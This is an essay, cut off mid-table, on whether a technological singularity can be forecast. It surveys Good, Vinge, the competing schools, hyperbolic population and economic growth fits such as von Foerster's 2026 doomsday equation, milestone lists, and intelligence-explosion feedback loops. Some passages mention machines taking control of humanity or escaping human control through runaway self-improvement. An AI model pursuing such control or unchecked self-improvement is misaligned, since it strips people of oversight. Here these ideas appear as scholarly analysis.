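# Can a Technological Singularity Be Forecast, and Is It Worth Studying What Would Follow?

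## What is being forecast when people speak of a singularity?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical, historically sudden transition driven by intelligence greater than human. Writers usually expect that intelligence to be a computer system, though some have also proposed enhanced brains and networks of people and machines. Most versions of the idea involve superintelligence, meaning a mind or system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Many also involve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. People disagree about whether anyone can forecast such a transition, and about whether anyone can say enough about the society after it to make studying it worthwhile. Both arguments tend to make little progress because people use "singularity" for quite different claims.

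### From von Neumann to Vinge

An early use of the word "singularity" appears in Stanislaw Ulam's long memoir of his friend John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. Von Neumann was a mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. In one sentence of *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and faster, as if heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which people's lives could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam paraphrased the conversation, so a reader cannot tell which man chose the word, and he reported no mention of intelligent machines.

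To a mathematician, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance because its value goes to infinity. A page later Ulam describes von Neumann's habit of forecasting from his huge knowledge of history as "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation means extending a function beyond the region where it was first known, and a singularity can block this. Ulam does not connect the two remarks. He reports that von Neumann guessed well about the events leading to the Second World War and about the war itself, but then wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately.

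Thinking machines came into the idea separately. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing as saying in 1951 that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) added that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one. He said an "explosion" would follow, people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines, and the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

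The most widely quoted version came a few years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually dated to 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

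Good defines his machine as one that beats every human at everything, including designing machines, so it could be expected to design a better second machine. The argument doesn't establish how long the second machine would take to arrive or how much better it would be, and an explosion depends on both. Good nevertheless thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way". He expected the first one to use vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to predict how the machines designed by machines would work, asking in his abstract, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

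Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, joined von Neumann's word to Good's argument. He had written about the idea for *Omni* magazine in 1983, but the text that most people cite is a talk he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years later. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, named four ways in which intelligence greater than human might arise:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
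- large networks that wake up together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

All but the biological route depend on better computer hardware, and hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades. From that trend he concluded that the event would come within thirty years. Enthusiasts had been promising AI in thirty years for thirty years, as a friend had pointed out to him, so he pinned himself down: he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. (The window is still open.)

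He expects a break, and not just more progress, because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which works only through trials in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at much higher speed would stand to humans roughly as humans stand to other animals. It would also start making still more intelligent minds, on a still shorter time scale.

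Vinge acknowledged that the weak point in his forecast was the comparison between computers and brains. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines, a minority put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own window. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case computers might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubles every eighteen months, the smaller gap takes about 15 years to close and the larger one about 50. Vinge thought that with the larger gap there might be no singularity at all. Engineers would fail to automate the design work needed for further progress, hardware performance would level off early in the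 2000s, and the result would look like both a golden age and the end of progress.

He added that software would probably lag behind hardware and go through many false starts. His estimate therefore combines a trend extrapolation with a guess about the point on the trend at which the singularity would occur. Twelve years later, in a talk, Vinge (2005) advised computer professionals not to believe any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and presented the singularity as one of four scenarios. He still thought it was the most likely scenario that was not a disaster.

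### Three schools

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" for several different theses. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

*Accelerating change* is the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It holds mainly that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong form holds that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so one can predict fairly precisely when AI and other inventions will arrive.

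The *event horizon*, or prediction horizon, is Vinge's version of the singularity. Its core claim is that better-than-human minds will make the future different in kind, and stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict what such a mind will do without being at least as intelligent, just as nobody can predict a chess computer's moves without playing at its level. The future after such minds exist would therefore be absolutely unpredictable.

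The idea of an *intelligence explosion* comes from Good, and Yudkowsky counts himself in this school. The argument is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process produces superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

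The three core claims are compatible, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of AI smarter than people to predict what the world will have in 2099. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, the forecaster is trying to predict what a smarter mind will do, which no human can. If the strong explosion claim is true, the curve is wrong, because its slope reflects how fast human researchers worked, and after smarter minds arrive, research would run at the speed of transistors. The smooth curve to 2099 holds only if both of these claims are false. The two are also hard to reconcile with each other, since the explosion claim that "it will climb rapidly to near the physical limits" is a prediction about what happens after the horizon.

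Vinge used a hardware trend to estimate when the singularity would happen, and argued that superhuman minds would make what followed unpredictable. These two claims are consistent because he extended the trend only up to the event, and a forecaster can claim to know roughly when something will happen without claiming to know what comes after. The inconsistency arises when people want to forecast the date, a runaway growth in intelligence and a detailed picture of 2099 together.

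Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine uses of the word and treats Yudkowsky's three schools as the major groupings. Some of the others are quite different. One is a "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection increases both rewards and instability until a crisis changes the rules. Another is the inflexion point, when technology stops speeding up and begins to slow down, which is close to the opposite of what most people have in mind. Yudkowsky had already objected that this definition picks out a moment in history without explaining why anything follows from it.

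### Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and infinity

The last item on Sandberg's list is infinite progress, in which the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite within a finite time. Sandberg remarks that "few, if any" hold this to be plausible. Critics still hear a mathematical term, assume a mathematical infinity, and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Vinge, however, agreed with a commentator in 1998 that his version did not imply that anything becomes infinite. In his 2005 talk, he explained that the word drew on the mathematical idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and the physical idea that what lies beyond is harder to know, as with a black hole.

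Infinity comes up in this discussion because of hyperbolic growth. A quantity that grows exponentially increases by the same percentage every year, so each doubling takes the same time. When a quantity grows hyperbolically, the percentage rises as the quantity grows. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years. In the table, both quantities start at 1 and double in the first fifty years.

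| Year | Exponential: size | Hyperbolic: size | Hyperbolic: yearly growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 2% |
| 75 | 2.8 | 4 | 4% |
| 90 | 3.5 | 10 | 10% |
| 99 | 3.9 | 100 | 100% |
| 99.9 | 4.0 | 1,000 | 1,000% |
| 100 | 4 | no finite value | no finite value |

The exponential quantity grows at about 1.4% a year throughout. The hyperbolic one takes 50 years to double, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, and this infinite series of intervals adds up to 100 years.

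Sandberg gives the general equation X′ = gX^φ, in which the speed at which knowledge X increases equals a constant g times X raised to the power φ. When φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential and X stays finite at every date. When φ is even slightly above 1, existing knowledge speeds up the search for more knowledge more than proportionally, and X goes to infinity at a finite date. The hyperbolic columns have φ = 2 and g = 0.01.

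An exponential curve does not single out any year, so anyone who wants a date has to choose a threshold separately, as Vinge did with hardware equal to the brain. A hyperbola gives a date, the point where it reaches infinity, but it must be wrong by then, since no physical quantity becomes infinite. The astrophysicist Piet Hut makes the comparison with his own field in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017), where he says that when a prediction leads to division by zero, one can be sure that new laws will set in. A hyperbola can therefore forecast a date by which the old pattern must have broken, but not what replaces it. Sandberg is more hopeful about such models, and thinks that one may fit current or near-future growth accurately even though it eventually stops applying.

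The two curves are also hard to tell apart in practice, although only the hyperbola blows up. In year 25 of the example, the exponential stands at 1.41 and the hyperbola at 1.33, a difference that the usual errors in measuring an economy could obscure.

### Claims that can come apart

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson recounts that in 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguished three things that people call the singularity. *Verticality* is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. *Superintelligence* is the claim that people will create minds greater than human ones. *Unpredictability* is the claim that we can foresee almost nothing beyond some date.

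Bostrom thought that Vinge believed all three, and asked whether, if only the first two came true, we should say that the singularity had not happened or that it had happened but Vinge was wrong about its nature. Two people could therefore agree on every event and still disagree about whether there was a singularity. Other combinations are just as easy to imagine, such as superintelligence without verticality, in which machines surpass people in every field but then improve only slowly because each advance is harder than the last.

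Unpredictability is a poor definition for another reason. In a mailing-list post titled *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) observed that if "singularity" means the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, then it does not occur for anyone who finds a way to predict something, even while everything around that person accelerates wildly. Whether superhuman minds really are unknowable to us is a separate dispute, in which Vinge made a partial concession. Hanson (1998) reported in *Singularity* that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally.

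In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and that the progress it brings would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Speed is no longer part of his core position, but he treats it as something to plan for, distinguishing a hard takeoff, which takes days or hours, from a soft one, which takes years. Later writers extend the terms to months and decades respectively. Asked to bet, he ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome. He ranked no singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage complexity.

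Bostrom eventually gave up on the word "singularity." In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, he sets aside the "miscellaneous notions" people gather under it.

Separating the claims leaves four questions. Will a transition of this kind happen? When will it happen, and how fast? What sort of society would follow? Is it useful to study that society beforehand?

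People who are confident about one of these are often silent about the next. The accelerating-change school says a good deal about timing. Good's argument, apart from his guess about the twentieth century, does not depend on a date. It concerns what happens once a certain machine exists, and it would be just as sound if that machine were three hundred years away. A believer in the strong event-horizon claim can accept both a date and a runaway but must still decline to describe the society that follows. Whether such a description would be useful is a separate question. A correct one could help nobody if nothing people do now would change that society, while one that is wrong in most of its details might still alert them to a choice they had not noticed. Vinge himself went on describing such societies, "usually after acknowledging that I shouldn't have any business doing so", as he wrote in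 a message that Hanson forwarded to the Extropians email list, where the discussion had continued.

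## Can past growth curves tell us whether and when it will come?

A hyperbolic growth curve reaches infinity at a specific date, so people trying to forecast a singularity from historical data have mostly looked for hyperbolas. They have found them in world population, economic output, share prices and lists of evolutionary milestones. The most famous of these curves reaches infinity in November 2026. It stopped fitting the data about thirty years before that date, and the reasons it failed are relevant to several of the others.

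### Where a finite date comes from

Suppose that X is the size of a population, an economy or a stock of knowledge, and that it grows according to

dX/dt = aX^(1+b)

where a and b are positive constants. This is Sandberg's general equation again, with φ written as 1 + b. The growth rate is aX^b, so b measures how strongly size speeds up growth. Moving the X terms to one side and integrating from today, when t = 0 and X = X0, gives

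1/X^b = 1/X0^b − a·b·t

The right-hand side falls in a straight line as time passes, and it reaches zero at

t* = 1/(a·b·X0^b)

The left-hand side is zero only if X is infinite, so t* is the date of the singularity. With a = 0.01 and X0 = 1, that date is 100 years away if b is 1, 200 years if b is 0.5, and 1,000 years if b is 0.1. A forecaster needs today's size, which is easy enough to find, and a and b, which have to be estimated from past growth. Other things being equal, a modest error in b moves the date by a century or more.

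A small change in a growth model can determine whether it predicts a singularity at a finite date. Sandberg describes models by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which knowledge, X, grows at a rate equal to X times a slowly rising factor. If that factor is 1 + log X, knowledge grows extraordinarily fast but stays finite at every date, whereas if it is 1 + (log X)², knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date. Historical records are very unlikely to be good enough to show which of the two a civilisation is following.

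Why should b be above zero at all? The usual answer is a mechanism that the economist Michael Kremer built into a model, which Sandberg summarises. Output depends on technology and labour, with diminishing returns. In a poor farming world, people turn any extra output into more surviving children and not into higher incomes, so output per head stays at subsistence and better technology simply supports more people. Technology in turn improves at a rate proportional to population, because more people means more inventors, and each invention builds on earlier ones. Putting the two halves together gives

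dL/dt = constant × L²

where L is population. This is the equation above with b = 1. Kremer checked it against history and found that the population's growth rate had indeed been roughly proportional to its size.

### The equation that ends in November 2026

Three decades before Kremer, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, reached almost the same equation by a different route. *Doomsday* argued that the standard assumption in population biology, that crowding slows growth, might not hold for a species that can communicate. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food as their numbers grow, and their population levels off along an S-shaped curve. Humans, however, form coalitions, and in the limit the whole species acts like one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition might play that game better, so more people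 might mean faster growth. The paper set the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is population, and estimated k from the data.

The data were 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, after they had thrown out those that seemed to copy one another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a b of about 1.01, almost exactly Kremer's value. The typical gap between the estimates and the curve was about 7%, and the margin on the date was plus or minus five and a half years. The day that falls 87% of the way through 2026 is 13 November, which is a Friday.

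A forecast with a margin of five years on either side can't single out a particular Friday. The historian Alan MacEachern, who has been through von Foerster's papers, points out in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character when he defended the article. When the article appeared, *Time* reported that he didn't really believe the human race would breed itself to infinity. But the article does contain a serious argument, and its equation gave forecasts that can be checked. The table compares some of them with demographers' current population estimates.

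| Year | Von Foerster's curve (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1804 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 |
| 2020 | 27 | just under 8 |

For more than thirty years after publication, the forecast was too low. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway between publication and doomsday. The curve overtook population soon afterwards. By 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*, one of many articles that revived the story that year.

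The break came earlier than the totals suggest. On von Foerster's curve, the yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5% in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 14% in 2020. The real growth rate was above the curve in the 1960s, peaked at about 2.1% in 1970, and then fell. The population grew from four billion to five billion between 1974 and 1987, an average of 1.7% a year, while the rate on the curve reached almost 2.5% by 1987. The surplus built up in the 1960s hid this shortfall for two decades, so someone who checked only the total would have called the forecast a success in 1990, some twenty years after the acceleration had stopped.

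The acceleration stopped because one link in Kremer's chain broke. Technology and food supplies kept improving, but parents stopped using the surplus to raise more children. According to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), medicine, hygiene and food production had driven the boom by keeping more children alive. Once more children survived, families chose to have fewer, especially as contraception and city life spread. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts the global birth rate at slightly under half its 1960 level. Von Foerster and colleagues had recommended halving the birth rate, but they thought this would take a deliberate control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", which would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline.

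Even without that change, the curve had to fail before 2026. A growth rate of 14% would double the population within about five years, and there is a limit to how fast people can have babies, however much food they have, which the equation leaves out. The equation also fails when run backwards. As the original paper reported, it places the first human being about 200 billion years ago, roughly eight times the age of the universe as astronomers then estimated it.

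The end of hyperbolic population growth removes the old route to an economic singularity. Extra output no longer leads to more people, and so no longer to more inventors, which is consistent with the world economy having kept growing since about 1960 without speeding up. Other routes are possible in theory. Sandberg describes a model in which the flow of new technology depends on existing technology raised to a power θ and on research capital raised to a power β. If θ and β add up to more than 1, doubling both technology and research capital more than doubles the flow of new technology, and output goes to infinity at a finite date even if the population never changes. He adds that economists tend to choose equations that exclude this case because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. That is a reasonable objection to infinite growth, but it doesn't tell us whether growth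 will accelerate for the next fifty years. Machines that could do research would restore the link between output and inventors in a new form, because money could then buy researchers directly.

### Refitting the curve after it broke

Forty years later, two geophysicists, Johansen and Sornette (2001), tried again with more data and a more elaborate curve in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They used United Nations population figures for the years 0 to 1998, an estimate of world output over the same period, and several stock indices, including a version of the Dow Jones extended back to 1790. All of these had grown faster than exponentially over most of the record. That much is robust, and it surprised people who thought exponential growth was the extreme case.

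The date is much less robust. When Johansen and Sornette fixed the singularity at 2030, 2040 or 2050, all three versions captured the acceleration, though a later date matched recent figures better and early figures worse. When they let the computer choose the date, it gave 2078 for population and 2067 or 2068 for the two American stock indices. To narrow this down, they added waves to the curve that get shorter as the singularity approaches, like those physicists see before some materials break. With these waves, the best fit for population was 2056, and a second solution gave 2079. They then refitted the curve after dropping or adding a few data points at either end. Seven of the eight versions roughly agreed, and the exception used data that stopped in 1970. They based their headline result of 2052, give or take ten years, on those seven.

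They emphasized that a separate fit to the Dow Jones gave 2053. But that fit had many competing solutions too. They kept only those whose parameters fell within ranges suggested by their earlier work on stock market crashes, which left five, and the best of these gave 2053. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the method had left them less room to choose among solutions.

The fit also predicted that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, which left about two years for it to multiply by two and a half and reach 100,000 on time. Johansen and Sornette had warned readers to take the later part of the extrapolation with a "hand-full of salt". Being several years late is not bad for a long-range forecast of share prices, but the index rose more slowly than predicted,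 as one would expect if the acceleration had weakened.

The early data have a more basic problem. Johansen and Sornette's population series has only three points for the first fifteen centuries, before 1500. They also mention that all population statistics for past centuries come from some sort of statistical model. A smooth curve fitted to such a series therefore partly reflects the smoothness that earlier scholars put into it.

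Revisions to those early numbers can be huge. Von Foerster's curve gives about 95 million people for the year 1, and his estimates lay close to his curve, so the ones he used for antiquity were evidently not much higher. Johansen and Sornette's introduction gives 300 million. From the year 1 to about 1600, the population grows more than fourfold on his curve but only doubles on their figures. Scholars' estimates of growth have therefore differed by a factor of two for most of the period the hyperbola is supposed to describe.

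The same looseness appears in a small interactive model that accompanies *End of the world in 2026?*, where moving doomsday to about 2100 and raising the exponent from 0.99 to 1.17 also produces a reasonably good match. In plain power-law fits, the best date was 2026 with data up to 1958 and 2078 with data up to 1998, so 40 more years of data moved the singularity 52 years later. The comparison is rough because the two fits used different estimates and slightly different equations, but a forecaster should expect the predicted date to move later faster than time passes once growth has stopped following the curve.

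Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since 1970, and they saw the slowdown as support for their theory. They argued that real systems never reach a mathematical infinity because friction and finite size round off the peak. A slowdown starting 80 years before the predicted date, a gap equal to 4% of the period studied, would then be a sign that humanity had already entered the transition to a new regime. This is a fair description of how singularities behave in physics, but it is flawed as a forecast because both continued acceleration and its end count in favour of the theory. Willms concluded from the same slowdown that the data no longer support the model, and replaced it with equations in which population levels off.

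### Steps instead of a smooth curve

The economic record can also be read quite differently, as a sequence of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. Hanson, the economist who collected comments on Vinge's idea, fitted such a sequence to the history of world output. According to Sandberg, three modes were enough to fit the last two million years well, with doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. A hyperbola fitted worse. The transitions between modes were fairly quick, each taking less time than the economy had previously needed to double.

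The two sides drew different conclusions from the same data. Johansen and Sornette used an output series by the economist Bradford DeLong, which Hanson had given them. They got a single accelerating curve with a singularity in the middle of this century, while Hanson got long stretches of steady growth with a jump between them.

If the pattern of steps continues, we can guess the next doubling time from the earlier ratios. Farming doubled the economy about 246 times as fast as hunting (224,000 divided by 909), and industry about 144 times as fast as farming (909 divided by 6.3). Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by those ratios gives a next doubling time of 9 to 16 days. If each mode also lasts for about the same number of doublings, the next transition should come in the twenty-first century.

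Those figures rest on only two past transitions and on a doubling time for industry that looks too short. An economy that doubles every 6.3 years grows by more than 11% a year, and the world economy has never grown nearly that fast. A doubling time of about 20 years is closer to recent experience. Using 20 years throughout reduces the jump from farming to industry to a factor of 45 and puts the next doubling time at between one month and five months. That would still be astonishing, but changing the doubling time for industry has raised the low end of the estimate about threefold and the high end about tenfold, and people could be expected to know that number because they are living through the industrial period.

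If history follows a hyperbola, the past sixty years without acceleration are strong evidence that the process has ended. If history moves in steps, sixty years of steady growth is what one would expect in the middle of a mode, so it doesn't count against this view. But growth figures would then give no warning of the next transition before it starts. How seriously to take the pattern of steps depends partly on how abrupt the earlier transitions were, which is a question for historians.

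### Counting milestones

Population and output figures with any claim to accuracy go back only a few thousand years. Ray Kurzweil, the leading figure in the accelerating-change school, wanted a trend that covers the whole history of life, so he used lists of milestones. He shortened one compiled by the physicist Theodore Modis to 27 entries, from the formation of the Milky Way through the first mammals and the invention of agriculture to the internet. The gaps between these milestones get shorter over time. Kurzweil concluded that the rate of "paradigm shifts", meaning fundamental changes in how a process works, is doubling every decade.

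Modis drew the opposite conclusion from the same list. Sandberg reports that he found the growth of complexity best fits a large S-shaped curve and that we are about halfway up it, so change should be near its fastest and will slow down. Modis also criticised Kurzweil's methods and questioned whether the data were independent and whether technological change accelerates in general.

Kurzweil's model gives double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising but, unlike in a hyperbola, nothing becomes infinite. Technology adds to knowledge and knowledge speeds up technology, which alone would give ordinary exponential growth. He gets double-exponential growth by assuming that the resources devoted to computing also grow exponentially. Sandberg wonders why those resources should grow at a fixed rate of their own when knowledge would presumably help to enlarge them. With that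 feedback, the model reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil resisted this step because he found it hard to justify in theory that knowledge should grow in proportion to its own size raised to a power above 1. He also thought infinite information unlikely enough to rule out the hyperbola, at least tentatively.

His own data seem to disagree with him. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned the gap after each milestone into a rate, the number of milestones per year, and found that a simple hyperbola fits the list almost perfectly:

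rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

An exponential fits much worse. Korotayev then repeated the exercise with a list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled at about the same time. The two lists' compilers worked independently from entirely different sources, and for long stretches their lists have little in common. The best-fitting singularity date for Panov's list was 2027.

This apparent confirmation may come from the way people summarise history. The hyperbola describes a list in which each milestone is nearer to the present than the last by about the same factor, which averages about 2.3 in the Modis list. Somebody summarising ten billion years on one page will tend to produce this spacing whatever happened, with a few entries each for geological ages, prehistory, the last five centuries and living memory. Sandberg points out that more information survives about recent times and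 that recent events seem more dramatic. Using different sources does not remove this bias, because Modis and Panov both looked back from around the year 2000. A fair test would take a list from a much earlier scholar and check whether its singularity fell in the 2020s or shortly after the scholar's own lifetime.

Adding up the formula's rate from 2000 to the start of 2026 gives between four and five new milestones, each supposedly on a par with the industrial revolution or the discovery of the structure of DNA. By 2026 they should be arriving about every eighteen months. An enthusiast could name five candidates and a sceptic could reject them all, and the method gives us no way to decide who is right. Counts of people and dollars don't have this problem, or at least not to the same degree.

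Korotayev accepts the curve and the date of 2029, but draws almost the opposite of the usual conclusion from them. He doesn't expect the milestones to keep multiplying. He reads 2029 as an inflection point, after which the pace of global evolution will slow down over the long term, and says there is no reason to expect the enormous acceleration that Kurzweil predicts.

### Does a series point to a date at all?

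Pedersen's half-joking blog post from early 2026, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, contains a better test than most of the serious papers. He took five measures connected with AI: scores on MMLU (a general-knowledge test for language models), the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the intervals between major model releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of research papers on "emergence" (the appearance of unexpected abilities in AI systems). For each measure, he fitted hyperbolas with different possible singularity dates and checked how the quality of the fit changed with the date.

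A hyperbola whose singularity is very far in the future is almost a straight line. If a series is growing in a straight line, moving the date later always improves the fit, and the "best" date is the last one the computer tries. A series that is curving towards a singularity at a particular date should fit best at that date and worse at earlier or later ones.

Only one of the five measures passed, the count of papers on emergence, which had a clear best date on a Tuesday in 2034. Straight lines fitted the other four better than hyperbolas did. A reader then pointed out that three of the MMLU scores were wrong. Pedersen corrected them and reran the analysis, but the date stayed the same to the millisecond because the MMLU scores had never influenced it. He concluded that human excitement about AI was growing hyperbolically, while the machines improved at a steady pace.

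The second half of that conclusion goes further than the evidence. Test scores and shares of code cannot exceed 100%, so neither could have shown a curve heading for infinity, even if the systems behind them were improving explosively. The code series also had only two data points, and a hyperbola can be fitted perfectly to those. A count of papers has no fixed upper limit, and many researchers move into a subject when it becomes fashionable. Looking for a singularity in AI requires a measure of ability with no upper limit, and the exercise didn't include one.

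Anyone who publishes a singularity date would still do well to show how much worse the curve fits the data when that date is changed. Sandberg mentions the astronomer Gerald Hawkins, who proposed an equation for the dates of great "mindsteps" in human thought that converges on 2053. Hawkins used only five data points, so a wide range of other dates would probably have fit about as well.

### What a diverging equation can mean

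Writers who agree that nothing will become infinite still disagree about how to interpret an equation that goes to infinity at a near-future date.

Johansen and Sornette take a growth curve that reaches infinity at a finite time as a sign of an abrupt change of regime. One of their examples is a coin spinning down on a table, rattling faster and faster. According to a simple equation, its speed goes to infinity at a definite moment, but air resistance and contact with the table stop the coin shortly before then. The equation correctly predicts that a change is coming and roughly when, but not that the coin will come to rest.

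The other interpretation is that the model is being used outside the range where it works. Sandberg, like Hut, compares such a model to theories in physics, where an infinity marks a point at which something the theory left out must matter. Von Foerster's equation left out the fact that parents choose how many children to have. Those choices became important long before the equation's population approached infinity. The resulting change of regime began around 1970 and took decades, and its timing had nothing to do with the date in the equation.

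A model by the political scientist Rein Taagepera, which Sandberg also summarises, shows that the same past growth curve can lead to different outcomes. The model links population, technology and natural resources. It produces hyperbolic growth as long as population and technology are small and resources are plentiful. What follows depends on which of these conditions ends first. If resources run short, population levels off and probably declines. If societies learn to recycle before that happens, hyperbolic growth continues for a while longer. If the population becomes large while resources are still abundant, growth continues at a double-exponential rate. In all three cases, early observers would fit the same hyperbola to the data and calculate a date for the singularity from it.

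These curves can also tell us only so much about the singularity if that means a transition driven by greater-than-human intelligence, because each fit assumes that the singularity will grow out of a large-scale process that was already under way. Sandberg observes that data of this kind can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion. Good's ultraintelligent machine could appear after a century of steady 3% economic growth, and perfectly hyperbolic population growth in medieval Europe would not make it arrive any sooner. Forecasting it would require examining how improvements in AI lead to further improvements.

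## Can a runaway be predicted from the way AI improves AI?

To predict an intelligence explosion, or runaway, from its mechanism, a forecaster has to know how much a given amount of research improves AI, and how much more research the improved AI can then do. Simple mathematics connects these two quantities and gives a sharp dividing line between progress that speeds up and progress that dies away. The published estimates fall on both sides of that line.

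### The argument in steps

Good argued in a single sentence that a machine able to design better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers divides that argument into three premises. The first is that people will build AI with roughly human intelligence. The second is that this will lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than the cleverest human. The third is that AI+ will lead to AI++, which is at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Chalmers makes each premise conditional on nothing getting in the way, such as a catastrophe or a decision to stop. He allows centuries for the first step.

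Whether the second premise holds depends on how people reach human-level AI. Parents produce human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't extend that method to produce anything smarter. If engineers reach human-level AI by a method they can extend, such as adding computing power or improving a learning algorithm, extending it a little further should give them AI+.

Chalmers supports the third premise by applying Good's argument repeatedly, with each system designing a slightly better one. To reach AI++, he needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. He thought this thesis was the most promising target for opponents. If a 10% gain in intelligence led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, every generation would improve on the last, but intelligence would never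 rise more than about 21% above its starting point.

AI could therefore keep improving itself without an explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky's central question was the size of the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much mental work you get back when you use mental work to make better minds. He drew some of his evidence from human evolution. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzees', and natural selection produced the difference in a few million years, with no sign that each step took much longer than the one before. If improving a mind became steeply harder near the human level, one would expect the process to have slowed.

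That is some evidence about difficulty, but natural selection did not get better at designing brains as brains improved, so the human case contains no feedback loop. Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger once tools and language made intelligence more useful. Yudkowsky treated the question as open and proposed that each side write down the curve of returns it believed in, so that some curves could be ruled out by checking them against history.

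### Software, chips and factories

Several feedback loops could drive a runaway, at very different speeds. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes three. In the software loop, AI systems improve training algorithms, data and other techniques, which developers use to train better AI systems. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so that factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more chip factories and the mines that supply them.

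The table gives their estimates. The last column counts powers of ten of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone keeps accelerating | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new leading model | about 50% | about 13 powers of ten |
| Chip technology | many months to print a large stock of new chips | about 65% | about 6 more |
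| Chip production | years to build new factories | about 80% | about 5 more on Earth |

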